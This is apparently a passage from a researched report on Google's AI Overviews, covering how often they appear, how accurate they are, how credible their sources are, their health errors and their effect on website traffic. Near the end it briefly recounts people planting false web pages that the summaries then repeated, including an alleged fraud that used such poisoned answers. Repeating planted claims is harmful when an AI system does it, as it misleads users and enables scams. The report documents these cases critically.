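These rules are too vague to predict whether a particular search will produce a summary. Google publishes neither its thresholds nor a list of restricted topics, so outsiders run many searches and measure the appearance rate, which is the share of those searches that show an AI Overview.

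### Testing the claim of 200 countries

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the geographic part of Taylor's claim in *The Rise of AI Search*. They took 11,372 English-language queries from nine public datasets and sent them to Google through SerpApi, a commercial service that can set the location of a search. They ran the list for seven countries in October and November 2024, repeated it for the same seven in late summer 2025, and ran it for another 236 that autumn. They describe this as 24,000 queries, counting the list twice and rounding up. The searches produced 2.8 million sets of results across all the countries.

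Using the same queries in both years is the main strength of the design. If people start asking Google longer questions, the summaries will appear more often even if Google changes nothing. With a fixed list of queries, a higher rate has to result from a change Google made.

The researchers found AI Overviews in 229 of the 243 places they tested in 2025, which supports Taylor's claim of "over 200 countries and territories". The total exceeds 200 only because it includes territories; there are about 195 sovereign states. The list on Google's help page includes Antarctica and Bouvet Island, which has no permanent inhabitants.

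The growth from seven countries to 229 is less dramatic than it sounds, because in 2024 Aral and colleagues tested only the seven countries where the feature was already public. Google began launching it in more than 100 others while that first round was still running. By Rijo's timeline, nine European countries followed in March 2025.

AI Overviews can also be available in a country but rarely appear there. In most places the summaries appeared on 55 to 70 percent of the queries, but the rate was 8.3 percent in Somalia and 7.4 percent in Iceland, where almost everyone is online. The study does not explain either low rate. Because every query was in English, it also cannot show how often people in Iceland get a summary when they search in Icelandic.

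### Which countries are still left out?

Aral and colleagues reported that France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had no AI Overviews in late 2025. Two of these countries have since gained the feature.

Turkey came first, about three weeks before Taylor's briefing. Google announced a gradual launch there on 18 February 2026, according to *Google AI Mode and AI Overview Finally Live in Türkiye*, a post by the marketing agency Zeo. On 2 November, the country's competition authority opened an investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode and ordered interim measures, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish watchdog opens probe into Google’s AI-generated summaries*.

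AI Overviews launched in France on 22 July 2026, more than two years after the American launch, according to Lellouche's *Google AI Overviews* (2026). Google introduced AI Mode there on the same day. The trade site PPC Land took the joint launch as a sign that the same obstacle had held back both products. It had earlier reported on French regulators' pressure on technology companies over copyright. Journal du Net's *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation avec les éditeurs* (2026) says Google launched the feature without consulting the press.

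Google's list of countries supports a legal explanation for France's absence. A version of the help page from between the two launches includes Türkiye but omits France, Martinique, Réunion and New Caledonia. These places are thousands of kilometres apart but are all French territory. Monaco, which France surrounds on land, is on the list.

Iran, China and Cuba were missing from the same version, and there is no sign that AI Overviews has launched in any of them since. Google has not run its search engine in mainland China since 2010, so the feature's absence there reveals little about the feature itself.

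Taylor's claim was accurate, but it left out France, one of Europe's largest countries, where people were still using Google without AI Overviews when he spoke.

### More summaries for the same queries

For the fixed list of queries, Google also displayed summaries more often in countries that already had them. In the United States, they appeared for 42 percent of the queries in late 2024 and 67 percent in 2025. The rate also rose in the other six original countries, with relative increases ranging from 44 percent in the United Kingdom to 82 percent in Brazil.

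The sharpest change was in queries that mentioned Covid, of which only 1 percent produced a summary in 2024 and 66 percent did a year later. Aral and colleagues connect this to an executive order that Donald Trump signed in January 2025, ending federal efforts against misinformation online, and they write that the change came "almost overnight". But they measured only two periods, almost a year apart, so their data cannot show when or why the change happened. The Covid category also contains only 74 queries. Still, the increase far exceeds the general growth in summaries, so Google very probably had a restriction on the subject and lifted it.

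### How the Washington University study worked

The 67 percent figure for the United States may not describe American searches in general. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study from Washington University in St. Louis, gives a much lower figure, based on 55,393 searches that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran between 13 March and 21 April 2026.

The researchers took their queries from Google Trends, a public site where Google lists popular or fast-rising searches. Every 24 hours, their program collected the trending American queries in 19 topics, from sports to pets. It entered each one into Google in a fresh Chrome browser with no cookies or history, so that earlier searches could not influence the page. It typed one character at a time with irregular pauses to avoid looking like a bot. Once the page loaded, the program checked for the AI Overview label and saved the full text and links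 of any summary it found.

The study ran entirely on servers in Northern Virginia, so it describes what Google showed a new, anonymous visitor in one part of the United States. It cannot show how the rate differs for people who are signed in or live elsewhere.

Summaries appeared on 7,583 of the searches, or 13.7 percent. Many queries trended for several days or under more than one topic, so the program ran them again each time. When Xu and colleagues removed the effect of these repeats, the rate rose to 16.0 percent.

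The rate also varied from day to day. It was higher than usual on some of the biggest news days of the period, although Google had said that summaries might not appear for current events. It reached 22.3 percent on 16 March, when people were searching for the Oscars and the college basketball tournament, and 32.1 percent on 2 April, around the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission.

### Questions, length and topic

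The form of a query made the largest difference to whether a summary appeared. Xu and colleagues counted a query as a question if it began with one of 15 words, such as "how", "who" or "is". Questions produced a summary 64.7 percent of the time, and other queries did 9.5 percent of the time. Fewer than 8 percent of the queries were questions, but they accounted for 36 percent of the summaries.

The frequency of AI Overviews also varied with the query's first word. They appeared for 84.3 percent of queries beginning with "how" and 73.4 percent of those beginning with "why", but only 47.9 percent for "who" and 39.8 percent for "did". This fits Google's stated rule, since an explanation of how something works can draw on several pages, while the answer to a "who" question is often a single name that a knowledge panel already supplies.

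Longer queries also produced more summaries, even among those that were not questions.

| Words in the query | All queries | Queries that are not questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| 5 | 33.9% | 18.5% |
| 6 or more | 58.1% | 38.7% |

Two-word queries are an exception to the pattern, showing AI Overviews less often than single words do. Many are probably the first and last names of athletes, actors and politicians, the type of search for which Stein said Google had stopped showing summaries. Two-word queries made up 41 percent of the sample, so they lower the overall rate considerably.

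For the traveller with the cat, wording could therefore determine whether an AI Overview appears. "Cat flight" is the kind of short query that rarely produced one, while "how do I take a cat on a flight to Lisbon" has the two features that most often produced one. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the subject and rely more on the answer. If so, the summaries appear most often for the people least able to spot a mistake, but the study has no data on users to test this.

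The rates for individual topics range from 3.5 to 46.1 percent.

| Topic | Searches | With an AI Overview | Appearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and leisure | 1,185 | 546 | 46.1% |
| Science | 1,560 | 622 | 39.9% |
| Health | 278 | 74 | 26.6% |
| Business and finance | 3,360 | 880 | 26.2% |
| Entertainment | 8,251 | 1,348 | 16.3% |
| Sports | 28,446 | 2,782 | 9.8% |
| Law and government | 2,924 | 280 | 9.6% |
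| Politics | 2,166 | 162 | 7.5% |
| Beauty and fashion | 142 | 5 | 3.5% |
| All 19 topics | 55,393 | 7,583 | 13.7% |

Xu and colleagues interpret the low rate for politics as a sign that Google makes undisclosed editorial choices. The topic table is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The rate for politics is only two percentage points below the 9.5 percent for all queries that are not questions, and law and government has almost the same rate as sports, which is not usually considered a sensitive subject. If most trending political queries are politicians' names and breaking news, Google could show few summaries for them without a special rule for politics. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare political and non-political queries of the same form and length.

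AI Overviews appeared for 26.6 percent of health searches, about twice the average rate. This is compatible with Google's paper, in which the company promises better sources for health questions rather than fewer summaries. The figure comes from only 278 searches, so chance could have moved it by about five points either way.

### Why the samples disagree

Published appearance rates for American or English-language searches run from 13.7 to 84 percent, mainly because the researchers chose very different searches.

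| Source | Searches in the sample | Appearance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending American queries, March and April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everything that 900 American adults searched for in March 2025 | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | Fixed list of English queries, about two-thirds questions, United States, 2025 | 67% |
| Hu and colleagues | Questions of three or more words about pregnancy and baby care | 84% |

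The 84 percent figure comes from *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which deliberately used well-formed questions on subjects that new parents need explained. It is almost the same as the rate for "how" queries in the Washington University study. Quoting it as the rate for health searches in general, or for Google as a whole, is a misuse.

The 67 percent figure has a similar problem. Almost nine-tenths of the queries on that list came from three datasets built around questions, one of which consists of questions posted on the website Quora, not searches. If the Washington University rates for questions and other queries applied to a list that was two-thirds questions, the overall rate would be about 46 percent instead of 13.7. The difference in the share of questions therefore explains roughly three-fifths of the gap between the two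 studies. The rest presumably comes from subject matter, since a list of lasting questions contains little live sport or breaking news, and from differences in how and when the researchers collected the pages.

The 13.7 percent rate in the Washington University data is probably too low for ordinary searches. The sample consisted of trending queries, which are about what is happening now, and just over half were about sport. People also look up recipes, symptoms and tax rules, which may never trend. Without the sports queries, the rate would be 17.8 percent.

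That is very close to the 18 percent that Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found for the Pew Research Center in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. Theirs is the best of the four samples for estimating an overall rate, because it includes whatever the panel members typed. But their measurements are the second oldest, after the 2024 round of the MIT study, and they retrieved the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the original searches. The match with 17.8 percent may be partly luck, because the two studies are a year apart.

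### An estimate of summaries per user

The figures below are estimates of how many AI Overviews a typical user sees. They are based on Taylor's two numbers and the two lowest appearance rates in the table, which come from the samples closest to everyday American searching.

| | At 13.7% | At 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Searches a month | 417 billion | 417 billion |
| AI Overviews a month | 57 billion | 75 billion |
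| Per user, with two billion users | 29 | 38 |

By this estimate, the average monthly user sees about one AI Overview a day, but the number varies widely between users. A student who types homework questions into Google all evening might see more in a day than someone who mostly searches for website names sees in a month.

Both rates are for the United States, but the search total is worldwide. In the MIT study, the United States rate of 67 percent was within the range for most countries, which is somewhat reassuring, but the study used the same English queries everywhere. People in Brazil or Japan search mostly in their own languages and may phrase their searches differently. Some of the five trillion searches also came from countries that had no AI Overviews at the time of the briefing.

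The search total was already old when Taylor used it, but updating it and the number of users changes the result little. If searches grew by 10 percent a year, they reached about 5.7 trillion a year by May 2026, when Pichai announced 2.5 billion users. The estimate would then be 26 to 34 summaries per user.

The appearance rate is harder to update. Google showed summaries increasingly often during 2025, based on the fixed list of queries. If part of that increase came after March 2025, when Pew's panel made its searches, the rate for everyday American searches was above 18 percent by the time Taylor spoke, and the estimate is too low.

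Another comparison suggests that this estimate could be too high. Dividing 417 billion searches by two billion people gives 208 searches a month each, far more than the 126 that an earlier study found for the average American. The gap is partly because the total includes searches by people who saw no AI Overview that month and so were not among the two billion. The earlier study may also have missed some searches. At 126 searches a month, an American would see 17 AI Overviews at the lower rate and 23 at the higher one. The public evidence supports an average in the tens per month, but is not enough to tell whether it is 20 or 40.

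## How accurate are AI Overviews?

Accuracy can mean three things for an AI Overview: its statements are true, the pages it cites support them, and those pages are reliable. In the airline example, the summary that took a ten-week age limit from an old forum post matched its source but was false. A summary can also give the right answer and link to pages that do not contain it. Researchers have mostly measured these separately, so a figure such as "91 percent accurate" or "11 percent unsupported" describes only one of them.

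The best-known errors date from the American launch in May 2024. As Aral and colleagues recount, Google's summaries advised people to eat rocks for nutrients and to glue cheese onto pizza. Elizabeth Reid, who had announced the launch, wrote in a blog post at the end of the month that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that the answer came from satire republished by another website. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. In both cases the model had repeated an actual web page, so the main fault was the choice of source. Reid wrote that Google then limited its use of satire and of user-written posts that could mislead people, and that many other screenshots were fake.

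### Do the cited pages support the summaries?

Xu and colleagues tested this on the summaries they collected in March and April 2026. They used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a language model from xAI, to split each summary into single facts that made sense on their own. Excluding 80 summaries with no factual claims and 12 that cited only social media left 98,020 claims from 7,491 summaries, about 13 each.

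A summary about the 2026 National Football League (NFL) draft, for example, became 13 claims. One gave the dates and the city, another the start of the first round, and five each named a channel or app that would show the event.

The same model then compared each claim with the full text of the pages that the summary cited, and chose one of five labels.

| Label | What it means | Example of a claim | Claims | Share |
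|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | *Good Grief* was Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a director (one page has 2023) | 1,367 | 1.4% |
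| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it, without entering orbit) | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS | 6,840 | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the clear and vague claims as supported, which comes to 89.0 percent of all claims. The other 10,816 claims, or 11.0 percent, are unsupported. The average is 1.44 unsupported claims per summary, but 41.9 percent of the summaries had none, and the rest averaged about 2.5 each. In 205 summaries, fewer than half the claims had support, and 64 summaries had no supported claims.

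If the average user sees 29 to 38 summaries a month, as estimated earlier, 1.44 unsupported claims in each would add up to roughly 40 to 55 a month. This assumes that summaries for trending searches are typical. Many of those claims will be true, even though the reader can't confirm them from the links. Coachella tickets, for example, may well be on sale at AXS. The contradicted claims are more serious, and there was about one for every three summaries.

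### How far can the 11 percent be trusted?

Two graduate students, one of them the paper's first author, checked by hand the 1,379 claims that the model had extracted from 100 summaries. They found 24 faulty claims, half of them faulty because they were unclear out of context, and none were made up. The model had missed 273 facts, so the 98,020 claims cover only about five-sixths of what the summaries said. In the NFL example, it left out ESPN, the first channel on the list.

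The students also judged 100 of the labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They accepted all 60 "ambiguous", "incorrect" and "omitted" labels. In both disagreements, the model's label was too favorable. Labeling errors are therefore unlikely to have inflated the 11 percent, and they may have lowered it. One of the 20 "clear" labels was wrong, and those 20 represent almost 83,000 claims. If one in 20 of all the clear claims were actually unsupported, the total would be about 15 percent, but a sample of 20 is too small to establish that rate.

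Other problems push the unsupported share up. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites, which often require a login or block automated visitors. If Google took a fact from a YouTube video, the model would not have found it in the collected pages and would have labelled it "omitted". Of the 9,449 claims labelled "incorrect" or "omitted", 5,658 came from summaries that cited at least one such site. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would drop to about 5.3 percent, which the researchers treat as a lower bound. That assumption is very generous, since a cited video is unlikely to support every one of these claims in a summary.

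Live information also caused errors. Only 48.2 percent of claims in the climate category had support, because most of the searches were for weather forecasts. Google takes temperatures from a live feed, and the researchers' program read the cited weather pages hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. The 5.3 percent still includes some of these claims, so it is not a strict minimum. Allowing for errors in both directions, the true share of unsupported claims is probably between 5 and 15 percent. Even 5 percent is hard to reconcile with the statement in Google's 2025 paper that AI Overviews shows only information that high-quality web results support.

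Health had the highest rate of support, at 94.8 percent, followed by politics at 93.7 percent. The rate for jobs and education was 76.9 percent, but it rises to 87.7 percent without searches about school closures, which districts update by the minute. Google says it applies stricter rules to health, and it may well do so.

The 94.8 percent figure is not meant to cover advice, however, which may be the part of a summary that matters most to someone who is ill. Xu and colleagues instructed the model to skip advice, instructions and recommendations because these are hard to mark as true or false. For example, the model should count a statement that a disease affects the pancreas as a claim, but leave out advice about which foods patients should avoid.

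### Do AI Overviews give the right answer?

Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, tested the accuracy of AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. It used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi's program typed each question into Google in a browser, tried again if no summary appeared, and took a screenshot of the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the summary with the known answer.

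*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that the summaries were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026. Between the two rounds of testing, Google moved its hardest questions from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

Some of the errors began with weak sources. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, though the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three pages it cited, a Facebook post had no date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia article gave both years. In another case, Google linked to a good source, the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but still said there was no record of his induction.

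Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied to the first complaint. Google prefers a corrected version of the test, but each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three points of each other. The second complaint is fair, since few people ask what year a cellist joined a hall of fame, and Google may do better on easier questions. The test also leaves out advice and recent news, where Google may do worse. In the article, a Toronto man asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and Google told him there were no credible reports of the death, directly above a newspaper headline about it.

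SimpleQA also tests one fact per question. A summary that dates the museum correctly and then names the wrong founder would count as right.

Google's tests suggest that searching the web helps a great deal. According to the Miami Herald, Google found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time without searching the web, compared with the 9 percent Oumi found for AI Overviews. The tests were not identical, so the difference is only a rough guide. A comparison with people who read the ordinary search results would be more useful, but Oumi did not make one, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out. Oumi's test therefore doesn't show whether users would make fewer mistakes by opening the links themselves.

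The Times article also says that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces a summary. At the appearance rates of 13.7 and 18 percent used earlier, the number would be seven to nine million an hour. That estimate still applies the error rate for difficult trivia to all searches.

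Google may also answer the same question differently each time. When Xu and colleagues repeated a search on a later day and got a summary both times, the text was identical in only 0.06 percent of cases and the set of cited pages in 0.24 percent. A single correct summary is therefore weak evidence about what the next person will read.

### Why did Oumi find less support?

Oumi also found that the cited pages supported only 67 percent of the claims in the summaries. Just a month or two later, Xu and colleagues put the figure at 89 percent.

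The results probably differ mainly because the two studies checked different amounts of each cited page. Google's citations often link to a particular passage. Oumi compared the summary only with those passages, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. Suppose a summary says that an airline takes kittens from 12 weeks and limits carriers to 40 centimetres. If the link leads to the sentence about age, and the size limit is three paragraphs further down, Oumi would count the size limit as unsupported, but Xu and colleagues would count it as supported. Oumi's method is closer to what a hurried reader sees after clicking, though checking the whole page is fairer to Google because the information is there.

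The questions and the models used for checking also differed. Oumi used one of its own models, HallOumi++, and has a commercial interest in showing that such tools are needed. Oumi reports that it checked the model by hand on a sample of 25 accurate summaries and that the model made few errors.

Between Oumi's two rounds, the summaries became more accurate, but the cited passages supported them less well. In October 2025, 37 percent of the correct summaries contained something that the cited passages did not fully support. By February 2026, the share had risen to 56 percent. Only 39 percent of the Gemini 3 summaries were both correct and fully supported. Gemini 3's training may have covered more facts, leading it to add true statements that were not on the cited pages. It may also have written longer answers, which had more room for unsupported statements. Oumi's data can't distinguish between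 these explanations.

### Are the cited pages reliable?

Two research teams disagree about how credible the sources in AI Overviews are. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than the ordinary results did, while Xu and colleagues found that its sources were more credible than the rest of the page. Aral and colleagues also found that it cited fewer left-leaning sites and more centrist and right-leaning ones than the ordinary results did.

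Xu and colleagues used a score for websites, from 0 to 1, that combines several sets of ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The pages that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.732, and the links on the same results pages averaged 0.611.

The advantage disappears when the comparison is with the links that people see first.

| First-page links compared | Sources cited in AI Overviews | First-page links |
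|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The scores for AI Overviews vary slightly because each row leaves out searches with no rated links to compare. The other column changes more because many social media posts appear lower down the page, where they reduce the average for the whole page but hardly affect the top three links. The researchers collected about 32 links per results page, and half of all the links led to sites where users post their own material, such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, compared with only 14.2 percent of the citations in AI Overviews.

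AI Overviews draws on slightly weaker sources than the first few search results. The gap is 0.017 points for the top three. Only a reader who picks links at random from the whole page would get much better sources from AI Overviews.

Aral and colleagues measured credibility differently. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, and merged its "medium" and "low" groups. Merging them can reverse a result. Suppose the ordinary results contain six high-credibility sites and four low ones, while an AI Overview cites five high and five medium. With the lower groups merged, the ordinary results rate higher, because 60 percent of their sites are high-credibility, compared with 50 percent for the AI Overview. If high counts as 1, medium as 0.6 and low as 0.1, the AI Overview scores higher, with an average of 0.80 compared with 0.64.

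The choice of ratings does not fully explain the difference between the two studies. When Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison using Media Bias/Fact Check's scores for factual reporting, AI Overviews still scored higher than the full page. A fourth measure, based on the links between news sites, showed no significant difference. The two teams also used different searches at different times, and may have counted different things as ordinary results. If Aral and colleagues' data left out some of the videos and social media posts that Google mixes into the page, the ordinary results would have looked better.

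Both teams could rate only some of the sites. Aral and colleagues had ratings for about a fifth of the domains on each side, and Xu and colleagues had scores for 60 percent of the cited pages and 49 percent of the other links. An airline's own page or a local vet's website would probably have no rating in either study, even though it may be the best source for a traveller with a cat.

In an audit of searches about pregnancy and baby care, Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by rating 144 frequently linked domains themselves. Low-credibility sites, mainly shops and social media, made up 17 percent of the citations in AI Overviews and 35 percent of the ordinary links. This agrees with the full-page comparison in the Washington University study. But sites of low or medium credibility made up nearly half of the citations in AI Overviews, and the medium group included commercial health media.

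### Sources from outside the first page

Xu and colleagues found that, on average, 29.8 percent of the domains an AI Overview cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Only 31.5 percent were among the top five results. They compared websites rather than individual pages, so the overlap in pages could be even smaller.

The background searches of query fan-out are a likely reason some sources were not on the first page. These outside sources were no worse than those also on the first page, scoring 0.757 on average compared with 0.724, and only 3.4 percent of them were social media or similar sites. But a reader who scrolls down to check the summary against the ordinary results may not find its sources there.

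Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources and the share of supported claims were largely unrelated, so better sources alone would not prevent unsupported claims. Oumi's figures give a similar impression, with Facebook making up 5 percent of the citations in correct summaries and 7 percent in incorrect ones.

People can also plant false information that Google then repeats. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that never took place. Google was repeating the claim within a day, according to the Miami Herald. Adriance replied that most such examples involve searches nobody would really make, and that Google's protections block the overwhelming majority of spam.

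An alleged fraud in the United States weakens that defence. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports the FBI's account of an Oregon man who posed as a professional football player. He and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women, using manipulated AI Overviews to support his false identity. Looking up a new partner's name is an ordinary search. The summary could also have passed a test like the Washington University one, because a planted page would support the false claim.

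### Pregnancy and baby care

Hu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with Google's featured snippets. They ran 1,508 questions in April 2025 and found both features on 322 results pages. The paper's headline figure of 33 percent is the share of those 322 pages on which the two gave inconsistent information.

Most of the conflicts were over numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts, and these accounted for 18.7 percent of the pages. Another 11.8 percent had other mismatches, such as a risk or condition that only one answer mentioned. Direct contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe", made up 1.8 percent. One of them was about eating feta in pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. For people who read only the highlighted text in each box, the rate of inconsistency rose to 40.7 percent.

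The audit does not establish whether the AI Overview or the snippet was wrong when they disagreed. If their numbers differ, the error may be in the snippet, or two reputable sources may give different ranges. The researchers also judged consistency by hand, and three of them agreed only moderately well on a test sample. The result is still awkward for Google because it chose both answers and put them on the same page.

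Only 11 percent of the AI Overviews and 7 percent of the snippets advised the reader to consult a doctor or another health professional. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such a warning. Some questions, such as when babies start to smile, probably don't need one.

Some of their findings are more favourable. They rated 96.6 percent of the summaries as highly relevant. They also reworded questions to be positive, neutral or negative, as in "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?", and found no significant tendency for the answer to follow the wording. This is reassuring given Google's warning that AI Mode may answer two versions of the iguana question differently, but the finding covers one subject and a different product.

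The researchers also found 157 summaries that Google had written but hidden from users. Sixteen percent of these had low relevance, compared with about 1 percent of the visible ones, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google therefore seems to run a further check after the model writes a summary, which removes some of the worst ones.

### Health answers and Google's replies

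In January 2026, The Guardian published an investigation of health answers in AI Overviews. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, according to HT World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and said it could increase the risk of dying from the disease. Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, according to Briefly's *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm*.

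Other summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, as Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) explains. A person with liver disease might therefore have concluded that their results were healthy. Such an answer could pass every test described so far, because the numbers may be correct for some people, the cited page may contain them, and the page may belong to a good hospital.

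About a week after the investigation, The Guardian reported that Google had removed the summaries for two of the liver searches. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed this two days later. Google told The Guardian that it does not comment on individual removals and works on broad improvements instead. Removing a summary for one exact wording is a narrow fix, since patients can phrase the same question in dozens of ways.

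The Guardian also examined the warnings that accompany medical answers. Google says AI Overviews will tell people when they should seek expert advice. But according to the Guardian's report, which the Irish Examiner republished as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the warning does not appear when users first see the advice. It comes below the summary, in smaller and lighter type. Google did not deny either point.

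AI Overviews can also lack links. In Aral and colleagues' searches, they showed references 92 percent of the time overall but only 50 percent for Covid queries. But the study included few Covid queries, and by spring 2026 every summary in the Washington University sample had at least one reference.

The problems continued after the January investigation. In July 2026 the American non-profit Common Sense Media rated AI Overviews and AI Mode an "unacceptable risk" for children. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* that the group had analysed more than 2,100 AI responses on child accounts with the SafeSearch filter on. Some responses were inaccurate, and some handled searches by people in a mental health crisis poorly. Google disputed the report. The 2,100 responses came from both products, so the total doesn't show how AI Overviews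 would have done alone.

The writer Tristan Mendès France tested AI Overviews with health questions in October 2026, three months after the feature arrived in France. He found that it recommended people he describes as conspiracy theorists or Covid sceptics. All 24 summaries on Lyme disease recommended a book by Christian Perronne, a doctor who defends a theory of chronic Lyme disease that 24 medical societies reject. The Paris hospital authority had dismissed Perronne as head of a department in 2020. None of the summaries warned the reader, Mendès France reports in *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google*. The sample is small, but such a uniform result is unlikely to be chance.

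Press investigations like these can reveal dangerous answers but not how common they are, because journalists look for failures and publish the worst. There is also no register of people harmed by AI answers. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that the platform holds the only record, users have no channel for reporting harm, and independent researchers cannot measure it. Some disputes over false answers reach the courts, and in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, according to Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*.

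### Do the summaries change what people believe?

An error matters more if readers accept it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Yiwei Xu, Saloni Dash and others showed people mock search pages. They report that people who saw AI summaries shifted their attitudes and their support for policies. The shift can be attributed to the summaries because mock pages allow a controlled comparison. But mock pages are a weaker guide to how large or lasting the effect is when people search for something they care about.

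Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment by two of them, Li and Aral, in which references increased people's trust in AI search results whether or not the references were correct. The effect was stronger among people with less education and those who did not work in technology. Aral and colleagues also cite experiments in which people using AI search finished tasks in half the time taken by users of traditional search. The AI search users were about as accurate when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

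AI Overviews may also strengthen beliefs that people bring to the search. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) presents Australian research by Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam. In their opening example, a person on a bus overhears that the council plans new restrictions under the name "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, and looks up the term. That person has no settled view, and the summary is probably the first thing they will read about it.

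## Do AI Overviews reduce visits to websites?

Someone who accepts a summary of "15-minute cities" may have no reason to open the pages it draws on. Publishers argue that AI Overviews reduce visits to their sites in this way. Google argues that the summaries make people search more, and that those who click are more interested in what they find.

The best evidence supports the publishers' main claim, that AI Overviews reduce visits to websites. In a randomised experiment in early 2026, AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites by about 40 percent on the searches where they appeared. A website's overall loss is smaller and harder to measure. For English Wikipedia in 2024, it was probably around 5 percent of visits from search.

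Digital Content Next, a trade body whose members include The New York Times and Condé Nast, made the publishers' case in mid-2025 with a survey of 19 member companies. Most reported a decline in visits from Google, according to Digiday. In November 2026 the American publisher Ziff Davis said its organic Google referrals had fallen about 37 percent (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

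Google's fullest reply is Reid's August 2025 post. She wrote that total organic clicks were "relatively stable" compared with the year before, and that outside reports of dramatic declines often used flawed methods or isolated examples. She accepted that some sites were losing visits, but said others were gaining them.

### Why before-and-after figures cannot settle it

The best-documented traffic figures come from Chartbeat, a company that measures readership for news sites. The more than 2,500 sites in its data received 33 percent fewer visits from Google Search in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Chartbeat later measured a year-over-year decline of 40 percent.

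The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting month. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that, in the same Chartbeat data, visits from Google were down only 21 percent since May 2023. If both figures cover the same sites, visits must have risen by about 18 percent between May 2023 and November 2024, even though Americans had been seeing AI Overviews for the last six months of that period.

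November 2024 was also the month of the American presidential election. Visits to top US news sites peaked that month and had fallen 30 percent by August 2026, according to data in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). So part of the 33 percent fall is probably a return to normal after an unusually busy month.

Other things changed at the same time. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) shows that direct visits to news sites also declined after May 2024. AI Overviews can hardly explain that decline, because direct visits do not come through a search engine. Google also changed its core ranking algorithm in August 2024, which could have moved visits between sites even without AI Overviews.

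By September 2026, however, direct visits were growing while visits from Google fell. This makes a general loss of interest in news a less likely cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of AI Mode, chatbots or changes in ranking.

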